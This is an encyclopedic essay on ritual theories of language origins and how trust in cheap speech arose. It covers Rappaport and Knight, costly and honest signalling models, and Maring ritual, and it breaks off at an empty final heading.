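# Ritual, costly display and the origin of trust in speech

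## Why cheap words need trust

Ritual theories of language origins are proposals, mostly by anthropologists, about how humans came to rely on speech. According to these theories, language requires listeners who will believe what they hear, as well as a clever brain and a flexible voice. The theories hold that early humans became such listeners by taking part together in rituals, which were fixed public performances such as dances, initiations and oaths, many of them long, painful or expensive. The American anthropologist Roy Rappaport developed one version from the 1970s onwards, and the British anthropologist Chris Knight developed another in the 1990s, drawing on evolutionary biology. Both addressed the same problem, which is that speaking takes almost no effort and lying takes no more effort than telling the truth.

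### Symbols and indexes

The word "leopard" neither looks nor sounds like a leopard. English speakers have settled on it, and anyone can say it as easily in an empty field as in front of the animal. It is a conventional signal, one that only shared convention ties to its meaning and that takes little effort to produce whether true or false. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a sign with a purely conventional meaning a symbol, and a sign with a physical or logical connection to the thing it shows an index. Smoke is an index of fire because fire makes smoke. An index is hard or impossible to fake, so an observer can rely on it without relying on anyone's honesty.

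Ape calls are closer to indexes than to symbols. A chimpanzee that finds food calls out of excitement and can hold the call back only with difficulty. Knight (1998), in *Ritual/Speech Coevolution*, argues that having so little control keeps the calls credible, because other chimpanzees can treat them as evidence of the caller's emotional state.

Apes and monkeys deceive one another. In one often-cited incident, a group of adult baboons was closing in on an adolescent male, who stood on his hind legs and stared into the distance as if at a predator. The adults turned to look, and he got away. Such a trick works for about as long as it takes the others to look. Symbols allow much more, because a speaker can use them when the things they stand for are absent. Rappaport (1994) observed in *On the Evolution of Morality and Religion* that this frees communication from the here and now. People can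 report on the past and on distant places, make plans and promises, and discuss things that do not exist. They can also tell what he called the "true lie", a falsehood about matters the listener cannot see that is much more elaborate than any ape's.

### Loud signals and quiet ones

In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described how signals should evolve when animals have reason to mislead one another. They treated a signal as a way for one animal to use another's muscles, more like advertising than the friendly sharing of information. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates the argument with dogs. A dog that notices an opponent's bared teeth can predict an attack and run. Once dogs react this way, a weak dog can gain by baring its teeth without intending to fight. Dogs that fall for every bluff then do worse than sceptical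 ones, so the bluffer has to add growling, bristling and staring to get the same effect. When interests conflict, signals therefore become louder, more repetitive and harder to produce as listeners become more resistant.

Shared interest has the opposite effect. When a bee finds nectar, both she and the hive-mates that will collect it benefit if they understand her signal. The receivers have no reason to resist, so selection favours signals that use as little energy as possible while remaining detectable, and receivers that respond to slight cues. Krebs and Dawkins called this "conspiratorial whispering".

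They gave no formal model, so Noble built one. In its simplest version, one player sees whether a hidden state is high or low, such as whether there is food nearby, and chooses whether to send a signal at some cost. The other player sees only the signal and chooses whether to respond. Signalling evolved only where both players gained from it, and they then used the cheapest signals available. Costly arms races did not start. In a more elaborate simulation, where signals varied continuously in strength, signals became cheaper as the players' interests became more clearly aligned. The prediction that shared interests lead to cheap signals therefore holds up well. The prediction that conflicting interests lead to costly signals needs correcting, because in the simple model a real conflict of interest leads to no signalling.

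Speech is like a whisper in that it is quiet and fast, has little redundancy, and leaves the listener much to decode. Knight takes these features as the marks of a system for passing good information to trusting listeners. But while bees in a hive are close kin, people talk all day to neighbours, rivals and strangers whose interests differ from their own. On Krebs and Dawkins's reasoning, such listeners should never have started paying attention.

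Rappaport disliked this way of thinking. In an earlier paper, from 1978, Dawkins and Krebs had included the sender's advantage in their definition of communication. Rappaport replied that nobody can manipulate a listener who does not already believe most messages, so signals within a group have to be honest nearly all the time. That seems right and is a good objection to the definition, but it does not explain how a population in which nobody believes anything could become mostly honest.

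### The chimpanzees who stop listening

In Knight's thought experiment, some unusually intelligent wild chimpanzees develop vocal signals with conventional meanings, which they can produce at will. Because the signals take almost no effort to produce, even a small gain makes lying worthwhile, and the chimpanzees soon start sending rivals to look for fruit that isn't there. The victims learn to distrust the signals, until no chimpanzee responds to them and they are useless to honest callers and liars alike. Knight suggests that this is why chimpanzees, for all their intelligence, have no natural use for conventional signals, since any animal clever enough to use words would also be clever enough to abuse them.

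He adds that there must be a threshold of honest use below which such a system cannot be stable. He gives no figure, but simple arithmetic shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose a listener hears a report and can either act on it or ignore it. Ignoring it changes nothing. Acting on it brings a gain of *b* if the report is true and a loss of *c* if it is false. If *p* is the chance that the report is true, acting on it yields on average

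*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

and this is at least zero only when *p* is at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). Let a true report be worth 2 and a false one cost 8. The threshold is then 8/10, and the listener should ignore every speaker unless at least 80 per cent of reports are true.

If 30 of 100 speakers are honest and 70 lie, acting on a report yields 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 8, an average loss of 5, so nobody listens. If one liar becomes honest, still nobody listens. The convert gains nothing and, if speaking takes any effort, would have done better to keep quiet. Fifty liars would have to become honest together for listeners to stop losing on average, and natural selection cannot produce such a joint change because it works through the advantages of individuals.

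Starting with mostly honest speakers does not help much either. With 90 honest speakers, acting on a report yields an average gain of 1, so listeners benefit from believing what they hear. But when listeners believe reports, speakers can gain by lying. Liars then multiply, and the share of true reports falls back towards 80 per cent, where believing stops being worthwhile. An honest system therefore needs one way to get above that threshold and another to stay there.

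The problem is worse for some kinds of message than for others. A vervet monkey that hears a leopard alarm and runs up a tree loses a few moments if the alarm is false and may save its life if it is true. With *b* at 50 and *c* at 1, the threshold is about 2 per cent, so the monkey should run even if nearly all alarms are false. Vervets do sometimes give false alarms, and Knight cites field observations that monkeys hearing an alarm scan the horizon as if for further evidence, yet the system survives. The problem is harder for messages that are harmful to believe wrongly and slow to check, and human talk contains many of these, such as accusations of theft and promises of help next season.

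The arithmetic also assumes that listeners can neither detect liars nor punish them. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that when they can, a signal can stay honest without being costly to produce, even if the animals' interests conflict. Its example is the male sparrow's black throat patch, which indicates fighting ability and takes almost no effort to grow. Other sparrows can test a suspicious patch by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds whose patches exaggerate their ability. Lachmann and colleagues predict conventional signals wherever interests coincide or the receiver can verify the message, and signals that are costly in themselves, like the peacock's tail, elsewhere. They argue that punishing liars could keep human words honest in the same way, however arbitrary the link between sound and meaning.

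This is a serious rival to any account based on ritual because it needs nothing so elaborate. It works best where claims are easy to check, but much of what people say concerns the absent and the future, and a listener has to decide whether to believe it long before checking is possible. Punishment also requires that the liar still be around. Knight makes a similar point about the rule of ordinary reciprocity, "if you lie to me, I'll never again listen to you". The rule works among acquaintances who keep meeting, but in a large and open population a liar can move from one victim to the next. Apes also seem clever enough to keep track of who has treated them badly, yet they have no words.

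Biologists still treat honesty as the basic condition of any working signal system. Hex, Isbilen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodality as a safeguard of honesty in communication and language*, describe two protections for signals that are too easy to produce to be reliable on their own. One is social control, as among the sparrows. The other is the use of several channels at once, which lets a receiver check one against another and makes the whole signal harder to fake. Watching a speaker's face therefore gives a listener some protection, but a calm face is weak evidence about events the listener didn't see.

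### Lie and alternative

Rappaport saw lying as the first of two problems that language creates. He called the second "alternative". If a language has enough grammar to say that YHVH, the God of Israel, is God and that Marduk, the chief god of Babylon, is not, someone else can say the reverse and act on it. People can also propose alternatives to any rule their society lives by. Where hunters share their meat, one can propose that each keep what he kills.

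A person who makes such a proposal may be sincere, so perfect honesty would not remove the difficulty. Rappaport distinguishes the truth of particular messages from the deeper question of what the social order rests on. The ability to imagine other orders gives humans a flexibility that no other species has, and he thought it must have been a great advantage. But it also means that people can imagine an alternative to any existing order. This affects trust in words too, because a promise gives little assurance if the person who made it can decide next month that promises do not bind. Rappaport notes that the philosopher Martin Buber considered lie and alternative the roots of all human evil.

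Rappaport therefore uses ritual to explain more than Knight does. Knight's paper offers a solution to deception, while Rappaport wanted to explain both how people come to believe one another's reports and how they come to treat one order, out of all those they could describe, as theirs.

### The platform of trust

Researchers on language evolution now often describe the first of these problems in terms set out in *Language origins* (Wacewicz and Żywiczyński 2018). *Language origins* defines the "platform of trust" as a social niche in which cheap but honest communication with non-kin is possible, because listeners tend to believe messages by default. Humans start by expecting honesty, whereas other animals start by expecting manipulation. The prevalence of lying is consistent with this, since a lie works only on someone inclined to believe it. Wacewicz and Żywiczyński use the term for a set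 of social conditions under which believing people is advantageous, rather than for a feeling.

They find that none of the mechanisms that keep animal signals honest accounts for language. Costly signalling doesn't, because words take little effort to produce, and indexes don't, because words are arbitrary. Kin selection covers only relatives, and reciprocity covers only stable pairs. Formal rules against lying need language to state them, so they cannot have come first. (The sparrows punish cheats without stating any rules, so this last point rules out only explicit codes.) A mother and her infant may form what the two researchers call an "island of trust", but their interests coincide far more than those of most pairs in a community, and the island has no obvious way of spreading. On this view, the platform of trust must also be very old. Even honest mime gives away information that a cheat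 could exploit, so trust had to come before both mime and speech.

None of this explains how the platform arose. Wacewicz (2021), in a commentary on Michael Beecher's *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, calls it something to be explained. Beecher had argued that a language needs speakers with almost no conflict of interest. Wacewicz answers that people do have conflicting interests yet communicate as if they did not, and that any theory of language origins has to account for this.

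Some theories start from kinship, some from the reputation that liars lose, and some from a general human readiness to cooperate, which Wacewicz and Żywiczyński favour. Others, like that of Dessalles (2020), in *Language*, start from the status that people gain by having useful things to say. In its simplest form, the ritual answer is that people who go through the same demanding or binding public performance become a group whose members can believe one another, so words become worth hearing inside the group even though they take little effort to produce. Rappaport thinks this works because participants publicly accept a common order, and Knight because members have made heavy sacrifices to belong. On the figures above, the performance would have to bring honesty among insiders to at least 80 per cent before their talk was worth acting on, without requiring anyone to take words on trust.

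## How a costly performance can prove something

A listener who cannot rely on anyone's word can still watch what people do, and some actions are good evidence because a cheat would not perform them. In the best-known account of such actions, the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's long train attracts peahens because it is a burden. A male who has survived while dragging it around has shown that he is strong. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to every kind of signal, arguing that signals have to be costly to be reliable. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, describe how the idea spread to the social sciences, where researchers used it to explain generosity, monuments and religious ritual. The American economist Thorstein Veblen had anticipated it there in 1899, when he argued that the rich waste money in public because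 only the rich can afford to.

Modellers soon found that Zahavi's first version did not work. If a peahen chooses a burdened male, her offspring inherit his burden along with his strength, which cancels the advantage of choosing him. Richard Dawkins objected that, by this reasoning, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi made a better suggestion, that males might adjust their displays to their condition because a display of a given size burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

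In a model the biologist Alan Grafen published in 1990, each male has a quality *q*, between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of advertising *a*. His chance of survival is *q* raised to the power *a*, so each extra unit of advertising multiplies it by *q*. One more unit leaves a male of quality 0.8 with 80 per cent of his previous chance, and a male of quality 0.4 with 40 per cent. Suppose the extra unit also raises a male's mating success by half. The better male's fitness then rises by 20 per cent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), while the worse male's falls by 40 per cent (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Females cannot see quality directly, but at equilibrium, where no animal can do better by changing only its own behaviour, better males advertise more and females judge their quality correctly.

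Economists already had a nearly identical model. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people.

### When faking does not pay

The general condition has two parts. Displaying must pay for people who have the quality in question, and faking must not pay for people who lack it. Let *V* be what a person gains when others believe the display, and *C* what the display costs that person. With the subscript 1 for people who have the quality and 0 for people who lack it, the condition is

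*V*₁ − *C*₁ > 0 > *V*₀ − *C*₀.

In Grafen's model, the same response is worth the same to every male, but the cost of signalling differs. A signal can also work when the cost is the same for everyone and the benefit differs. For example, a group might admit only people who go through an ordeal, say a week of fasting and beatings, which costs everyone 6 units. Membership brings 1 unit of food and protection each season. Committed people intend to stay for ten seasons, so they gain 10 units and end up 4 ahead. Uncommitted people intend to leave after four seasons, so they would gain only 4 units and end up 2 behind. Only the committed therefore go through the ordeal.

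Nestlings that beg for food may be in a similar position. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, point out that loud begging can attract predators to hungry and well-fed chicks alike, while a mouthful of food is worth more to a hungry one. A hungry chick may even lose more by begging, because it has less energy to spare, and still gain overall. Likewise, an ordeal in which the committed lost 8 and the uncommitted lost 6 would still keep the uncommitted out.

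Suppose an ordeal is equally hard on everyone, and membership is worth 10 to the committed and 4 to the uncommitted. Any hardship between 4 and 10 on the same scale will separate the two groups. At 3 the uncommitted would join too, and at 11 nobody would. A hardship just above 4 is enough, so a harsher ordeal only leaves the committed worse off. If everyone valued membership equally and suffered equally, no ordeal could separate them.

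The ordeal shows only that membership is worth more than 6 units of food to whoever went through it. A thief who expected to steal 9 units would go through it as readily as a loyal friend. Even if commitment and truthfulness always went together, the ordeal would have to keep out enough liars to reach the threshold of 80 per cent true reports. Suppose 30 people in a population of 100 are honest and all 30 join. If seven of the 70 liars misjudge their interests and join as well, 30 of the 37 members are honest, or 81 per cent. An eighth liar lowers the figure to 79 per cent, and listening is no longer worthwhile.

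### Sorting people and binding them

Some displays are convincing whatever they cost. When a spider shakes a web in front of a rival, the strength of the shaking depends on the spider's weight, so the shaking is an index of weight. Chisausky and colleagues add that a signal is strictly unfakeable only as evidence of the quality it directly reveals. A bird's intricate dance proves that it is agile but not that it is good at finding food, because an agile bird may have poor eyesight. The same limit applies to ritual. A man who dances all night proves that he has stamina, and a scar proves that something cut him, but inferring his loyalty from either is a guess.

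Many supposed indexes, signals that seem impossible to fake, may be costly signals instead. A stag's deep roar, for example, is a sign of a large body. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that a stag could in principle grow a longer neck and roar more deeply without becoming a better fighter, but that the neck would harm him more than the bluff would help.

A commitment works differently, because it changes what a person will have reason to do later. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed such moves in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy has reason to expect a fight, however timid the soldiers are. Giving up the option to retreat convinces the enemy, even if the bridge itself was worth very little.

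An initiation can also commit someone to his group. Suppose a young man plans to leave his group because he would get a benefit of 5 from staying and 7 from moving to another. If his initiation leaves a facial scar that other groups recognise and distrust, moving may be worth only 2 to him, and he will stay even if he has never felt any loyalty. The pain of the initiation doesn't affect his choice, because it is over whether he stays or goes. Rappaport thought that taking part in a ritual could create an obligation without requiring much sacrifice, an idea closer to a commitment than to a handicap.

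The economist Robert Frank extended Schelling's idea to the emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). People who would feel guilty about cheating have a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching, so their capacity for guilt acts as a commitment and makes them valuable partners. They benefit only if others can recognise this capacity. Frank argued that others often can, because blushing and other involuntary signs of emotion are hard to fake.

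The anthropologist William Irons applied this idea to religion, which he described as a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. People who hunt, fight or share food together all gain if everyone contributes, but each can gain more by promising to help and then holding back. A promise is therefore poor evidence of what someone will do. Years of religious observance are better evidence, because they take time and effort that a person with little stake in the community would rather spend elsewhere. Irons thought the main advantage of religion was that it helped people cooperate by showing them whom they could rely on.

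An advantage of regular observance over a single ordeal is that an impostor must keep making sacrifices for as long as the deception lasts. But if the community punishes people who stay away, the uncommitted will attend too, and attendance will no longer show who is committed.

### The case against waste

Honest signalling does not require waste. Under the condition above, the cost of faking, *C*₀, has to be high, but the cost to an honest signaller, *C*₁, only has to be lower than *V*₁ and can be zero. Grafen wrongly concluded that waste is necessary and that his model had vindicated Zahavi. He persuaded prominent sceptics, including Dawkins, and the biologist John Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi for doubting him.

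Lachmann and colleagues showed this with a toy model in which an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it advertises a higher one. Every animal then signals truthfully and bears no cost. The cost can also rise smoothly, and if it rises steeply just beyond the honest signal, the cost to honest animals can be as close to zero as one likes. Grafen's males bore a higher cost because of the particular cost curve he had chosen.

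A group can create a steep curve of this kind by punishing liars. Suppose the group in the example drops its ordeal and admits anyone who promises to stay for ten seasons. It catches half of the deserters and takes 12 units from each one it catches. Fakers then lose 6 units on average, as before, so the uncommitted stay away, while the committed keep all 10 units. If the group wrongly punishes one loyal member in ten, loyal members lose 1.2 units on average. Lachmann and colleagues found the same effect and inferred that, where receivers impose the costs, selection should favour clear and precise signals.

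Another advantage of punishment is that receivers can aim it at harmful lies. A buyer who finds that a car does 20 miles to the gallon when the dealer promised 30 may sue or warn others, but would hardly complain if the dealer had said 10. Punishment may also stay effective longer than a display that is hard to produce. Any animal that finds an easier way to produce the display gains by using it, and such discoveries can eventually ruin the display as evidence, whereas liars have no similar way to lighten their punishment.

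Lachmann and colleagues left open why anyone would punish, since punishing takes effort and each member would do better to leave it to the others. Organised punishment may not always be necessary. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which low-cost signals evolve between individuals with conflicting interests, provided that they interact repeatedly. Like ordinary reciprocity, this is of little use to people who meet only once.

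Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, replaced the separate examples with a general proof. In their model a signaller asks for an amount *z* of some resource, such as food from a parent, and gets a benefit *B* from it. The receiver does best by giving an amount *ẑ*, which depends on the signaller's true quality *q*. Honesty requires some further effect, *T*, that makes *ẑ* the best request for the signaller as well. When costs and benefits simply add up, *T* has the form

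*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *ε* is greater than zero. The term with *B*′ cancels what the signaller would gain by asking for slightly more than *ẑ*. The squared term makes the signaller worse off on either side of *ẑ*. *D*(*q*) is what an honest signaller pays or receives, and neither requirement restricts it. An honest signal can therefore be expensive, free or even profitable in itself. The peacock may be an example of how little the handicap matters, since Számadó and colleagues cite findings that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

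The proof applies to populations that are already honest and does not show how a population could become honest. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that signallers and receivers may instead settle into a partly or wholly dishonest equilibrium. This is a serious gap for explaining the origin of speech, because the difficulty there is how honest communication could start.

In a later paper, *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) propose that honesty can be explained by trade-offs, where one thing cannot increase without another decreasing. They argue that signals are honest when individuals of different quality face different trade-offs. When all face the same trade-off, all send the same signal and receivers learn nothing from it. For example, if edible and poisonous butterflies face the same trade-off in growing a wing pattern, birds cannot use the pattern to tell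 them apart. They support the theory with an earlier experiment in which people played a signalling game. Players were honest in every version where the trade-off depended on their condition, whether honest signals cost them something, cost nothing or brought an immediate gain.

Chisausky and colleagues accept that the handicap principle is false as a rule about all honest signals. They want to keep what they call the handicap hypothesis, which is that in some cases differences in cost keep signals honest and honest signallers do bear substantial costs. Bergstrom wrote the 2001 paper with Lachmann and Számadó, so the two sides share a starting point, and much of their remaining disagreement is about terminology. Both hold that signals stay honest because faking them would bring a net loss. Observation is needed to find out how often honest animals also bear heavy costs.

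### Does a ritual have to be expensive?

A performance does not generally prove anything by being costly. A ritual that demands little of its performers can be convincing if faking it has bad enough consequences, for example because the group punishes people who break their vows. This weakens an assumption in Knight's (1999) *Sex and Language as Pretend-Play*, which follows Zahavi in holding that the visible costs of a display make it more credible. Knight argues that people cannot replace a ritual with tokens that take little effort without losing its effect. Drummers have to strike the drums, and if mourners only state that they are sad, the funeral may have little point. He may be right about funerals, but wailing could be convincing because it is hard to do without feeling grief, however little energy it uses.

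Costly ritual is still a reasonable solution when a group has no better way to make faking costly. In the ordeal example, everyone bears the same cost. It must be more than 4 to keep the uncommitted out, so the committed must bear that much too. Lachmann and colleagues make the same concession about begging chicks. If the cost of begging comes from predators and is the same however hungry the chick is, honest begging is costly.

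People can be expected to use costly signals in one-off encounters, for qualities that others cannot verify, and where a successful lie gains more than any likely punishment would take away. Loyalty often cannot be verified in time. A war party cannot wait to see who runs away before choosing its members, just as a peahen cannot wait to see whether her chicks thrive before choosing their father. There is more reason to demand an ordeal of a stranger from another valley than of a cousin whom everyone in the camp has watched since birth and whose relatives can hold him to account. On this reasoning, costly rites should be most useful where people have to rely on others whom they can neither observe nor punish. How convincing a rite is depends on what it would cost someone who did not mean it, and the suffering of sincere participants is only a rough guide to that.

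### Bison over the hill

Suppose the ordeal has worked and the group knows that one of its members is committed. On a walk, she sees bison beyond the next hill. She cannot tell the others this by fasting or dancing to exhaustion. The ordeal was evidence of her commitment because it would not have been worth enduring if she were uncommitted. But it would have been just as hard wherever the bison were, or if there were none, so the others can infer nothing about bison from it.

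*The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* (2007) distinguishes motivational information, about a signaller's intentions or emotional state, from referential information, about external objects. Most animal calls seem to convey mainly motivational information, and so do costly displays. Knight finds the same limit when he considers whether symbols could have grown out of warfare. A war dance is an index of a coming attack, and the enemy flees to the extent that the threat looks real. The dance fails if the enemy recognises it as a bluff, so the dancers cannot use it to refer to something that everyone can see is not there.

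Giving each word its own cost would not solve the problem. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a fairly sympathetic relative for food in a language of six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". To stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" must have a high cost, but that cost is too high for someone who wants two apples. No set of word costs makes all nine possible requests both honest and worth making. The cost has to depend on the whole sentence, and it can, because listeners can punish a false sentence once they have understood it. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that any language that builds sentences out of words must separate what a signal means from what keeps its users honest.

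The woman who saw the bison therefore needs a conventional signal that takes little effort to make. The ordeal can at most give the others a reason to believe her when she uses the signal.

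## Rappaport on taking part in a ritual as public acceptance

On Rappaport's theory, the others could have reason to believe the woman who saw the bison even if she had never gone through an ordeal. He argued that people who perform a ritual together take on obligations in front of one another, even if the ritual demands little of them or some of them do not mean it. He thought this followed from the form all rituals share, so his argument begins with a definition of ritual.

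### What counts as a ritual

*Ritual, Time, and Eternity* (Rappaport, 1992) defines ritual as the performance of "more or less invariant sequences of formal acts and ..." that the performers have not encoded, meaning that somebody else laid them down. A congregation reciting a prayer that their grandparents recited meets every condition. A description of a wedding does not, because nobody is performing anything, and neither does a chat between friends, because they make it up as they go along. A dance that a child invents and repeats every night comes closer, but it is not a ritual because the child composed it.

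The definition leaves out purpose and subject matter, so a ritual need not involve gods, pain or expense. Rappaport thought it fitted the way the word "ritual" is used in the study of animal behaviour as well as in the study of religion. Its features come in degrees. In 1994 he wrote that the performers had not "entirely" encoded the sequence, which leaves room for a preacher's own sermon within a fixed service. He also recognised that formality is hard to define, as the anthropologists Laidlaw and Humphrey (2006) point out in *Action*.

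### Two kinds of message

Rappaport distinguished two kinds of message in ritual. Canonical messages are the fixed content, for example that there is one God or that children must honour their parents. Self-referential messages concern the performers' current state, such as their rank, wealth or group membership. In Rappaport's account, the people present can learn something new about one another from a ritual because the self-referential messages can change from one performance to the next.

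*Self-referential messages* (1999), a chapter in Rappaport's last book, links canonical messages to the invariant parts of a ritual and self-referential messages to the parts that can vary. For example, a rite may require people to sacrifice pigs without specifying how many. The requirement is part of the canon, and the number sacrificed shows how many pigs they could spare.

Some self-referential messages also change the state they report. A boy grows up gradually, with no clear day on which he becomes a man, but he either has or has not undergone supercision, a cut to the foreskin. Where the operation marks manhood, it both shows that he is a man and makes him one. In the next chapter, *Enactments of meaning* (1999), Rappaport concedes that this may look like sleight of hand, since indicating a condition differs from transforming it. He answers that he joined the two deliberately, because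 many rituals do both.

For Rappaport, the most important self-referential message in a ritual was that the performer accepts its canonical messages. He held that the words and gestures of a ritual represent an order symbolically, while taking part in the ritual is an index of accepting that order. If he was right, people can use easily produced, arbitrary signs to say what they are agreeing to, and by taking part they give evidence of their agreement that no one can fake.

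### From performing to accepting

Because other people laid down the sequence, nobody can perform it without conforming to it, and to conform is to recognise some authority over what one does. Rappaport thought performers were bound even more closely, because they are part of the liturgy while they perform it. A liturgy that nobody performs exists only in books or memories until people make it real again with their bodies and breath. Rappaport called it self-contradictory to reject the order while performing it, since performers would be rejecting something they were themselves bringing about. He concluded that performers indicate, to themselves as much as to others, that they accept the order.

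He also called such a rejection impossible, though a man can kneel in church while thinking that the whole service is nonsense. He can't use his kneeling to tell the congregation that he refuses to kneel, just as someone who signs a contract can't use the same signature to show that he has not agreed to it. In Laidlaw and Humphrey's summary, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch made the related point that chants, songs and set speeches leave no room for alternative replies, so it is difficult for a participant to resist one statement without rejecting the whole ritual order.

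Rappaport distinguished acceptance, a public act that both the acceptor and onlookers can see, from belief, a private state that only the believer can know, if anyone can. A man who kneels in a ritual accepts its order, whether because he believes in it or because his family expects him to.

To get from acceptance to obligation, Rappaport drew on the British philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin pointed out that people use some utterances, which he called performative, to do things rather than to report on them. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise. Austin held that he has promised even if he does not mean to keep his word, though in bad faith. When Hippolytus, in Euripides's play, protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not, Austin answers that our word is our bond. The American philosopher John Searle spelled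 out the reasoning in *Speech Acts* (1969). Someone who says the words of a promise under suitable conditions has promised, someone who has promised is under an obligation, and someone under an obligation ought to do what he promised. None of these steps depends on whether he intends to do it.

Rappaport treated participation in a ritual as performative in this sense. By taking part, people create an obligation, and breaking it does not cancel it, since nobody can break an obligation that does not exist. Citing Searle, he also suggested that there may be no obligations without acceptance, and that all immoral acts may be breaches of obligation. Homicide, for instance, is not always immoral, but killing someone whom one is obliged not to kill is murder.

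That larger claim is doubtful. Most people would say that a passer-by ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond even if the passer-by has never accepted an obligation to do so. But the account of ritual depends only on the weaker claim that people can acquire obligations by accepting them, which anyone who thinks promises are binding grants.

### What the Maring take on

Rappaport did fieldwork in 1962 and 1963 among the Maring of highland New Guinea, mostly with the Tsembaga, a group of about 200 people. In *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations Among a New Guinea People*, Rappaport (1967) observed that anthropologists usually looked for the effects of religion inside a single social unit, such as a congregation. He was interested instead in how the Maring used ritual to manage their relations with land, pigs, allies and enemies. The Maring had no chiefs who could give orders.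 Authority lay in a cycle of rituals that lasted from eight to about twenty years and took whole communities from war to peace and back.

When a war ended and a group still held its land, the men planted a shrub called rumbim. Each man took hold of the plant as it went into the ground. They killed their grown pigs for the ancestors who had helped them in the fighting, and promised more when the herd had recovered. By taking hold of the rumbim, a man publicly joined himself to the group and its land. He also took on a share of the debt to the ancestors and came under a truce, because the group could not start another war while the shrub was in the ground.

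The truce could last a decade or more because it took a long time to raise enough pigs. When people agreed that they had enough, they uprooted the shrub. This committed them to hold a festival, the *kaiko*, which lasted about a year, and to settle what they owed. The ban on fighting ended when the festival did, though they had not committed themselves to fight. Like the operation on the boy, the uprooting turned a gradual process into a yes-or-no event. Neighbours could easily find out whether the rumbim was still standing, even though they might find it hard to judge how far the Tsembaga had recovered from the last war.

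The mass killing of pigs at the end of the festival settled the debts. The hosts offered pigs to the ancestors and gave pork to the allies who had fought beside them. The ritual required these gifts, but their size depended on how well the hosts had done. The hosts could give only pigs they had, so a large gift of pork was an index of a large herd and of the work that went into raising it, and it also used up a lot of the hosts' wealth.

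Other groups came to the festival to dance, and in 1962–63 the Tsembaga entertained thirteen of them on fifteen occasions. The dancers were all men, and they spent hours putting on their costumes and paint. A visitor who danced was pledging to help his hosts in their next war. The Maring said that those who came to dance would also come to fight, and hosts used the size of a visiting party to estimate how many warriors they could count on.

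A party of thirty dancers proves that the visitors have at least thirty able-bodied men, but not that any of them is loyal. Dancing takes far less effort than fighting, and a man who intends to stay at home when war comes can dance as well as one who intends to fight. On Rappaport's account, however, he still pledges to fight by dancing. It is harder to say whether such men usually kept their pledges, because Australian officials had stopped warfare in the area before Rappaport arrived, so he depended on what people told him about earlier wars.

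### Obligation without sincerity

Rappaport argued that taking part in a ritual puts a person under an obligation, whatever that person is thinking. Dancing doesn't prove that a dancer's enthusiasm, loyalty or reverence for his hosts' ancestors is sincere, but it obligates him even if he is faking them. Rappaport therefore called insincerity irrelevant, and even harmless. Unlike Knight, who drew on his work, he was not a theorist of costly signals. He wrote that an act of acceptance is "not necessarily" expensive in any sense of the word, and yet is impossible to fake, because the act itself creates the obligation.

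Insincere acceptance can still harm the hosts. Suppose 30 visitors dance and 12 of them secretly intend to stay at home. After the dance all 30 owe help, but the hosts cannot tell which 12 don't intend to come. If the 12 stay away, the hosts go into battle with 18 allies when they were counting on 30. An effective ordeal would have kept the 12 out from the start. The dance does let the hosts name the men who failed them, who could otherwise say they had never offered to come.

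### Duress and mockery

The argument is less convincing when people take part unwillingly. *Ritual and Its Consequences* (Seligman, Weller and colleagues, 2008) quotes the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown's remark that public opinion in republican China could compel a reluctant magistrate to lead a ceremony for rain. By Rappaport's reasoning, the magistrate has accepted the order because he has conformed in public. He could have resigned, so it is not absurd to hold him to what he did. A prisoner whose captors drag him to a baptism has no such choice, and most people would say that he owes the church nothing, just as a promise made at knifepoint does not bind. Whether a forced performance counts as acceptance depends on what the community already thinks about force, not on the form of the ritual.

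Mockery raises a similar problem. An actor who says "I do" on stage has not married anyone, and Austin set such cases aside as not serious. Laidlaw and Humphrey make an exception for a person who is only "playing along" with a ritual. Rappaport can keep his claim without appealing to sincerity if he adds that an excuse must be as public as the performance. The actor differs from a real bridegroom in his intentions, but also visibly, because he has a stage, an audience and a script. A bridegroom who crosses his fingers behind his back is still married. The same rule excuses people who openly parody a Mass, who have accepted nothing, but not a secret scoffer in the congregation, who has accepted as much as his neighbours have.

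Even a serious performance binds only those whom others recognise as able to perform it. Maring hosts would hardly have expected help in fighting from a visiting anthropologist who joined the dance, because they already knew who counted as a dancer and what dancers were obliged to do.

This creates a difficulty for Rappaport's larger aim, which was to use ritual to explain how people came to have binding conventions in the first place. Austin's first condition for a successful performative was that people already accept a procedure with a certain conventional effect. "I promise" binds because English speakers treat it as binding. Rappaport therefore cannot simply assume a convention that dancing counts as a pledge. In his defence, people can see conformity without any convention, since anyone watching can tell that thirty men are making the same movements in the same order. But this shows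 only that the men are following a common pattern, which is not enough to put them under an obligation to one another.

### Acts that do not depend on intentions

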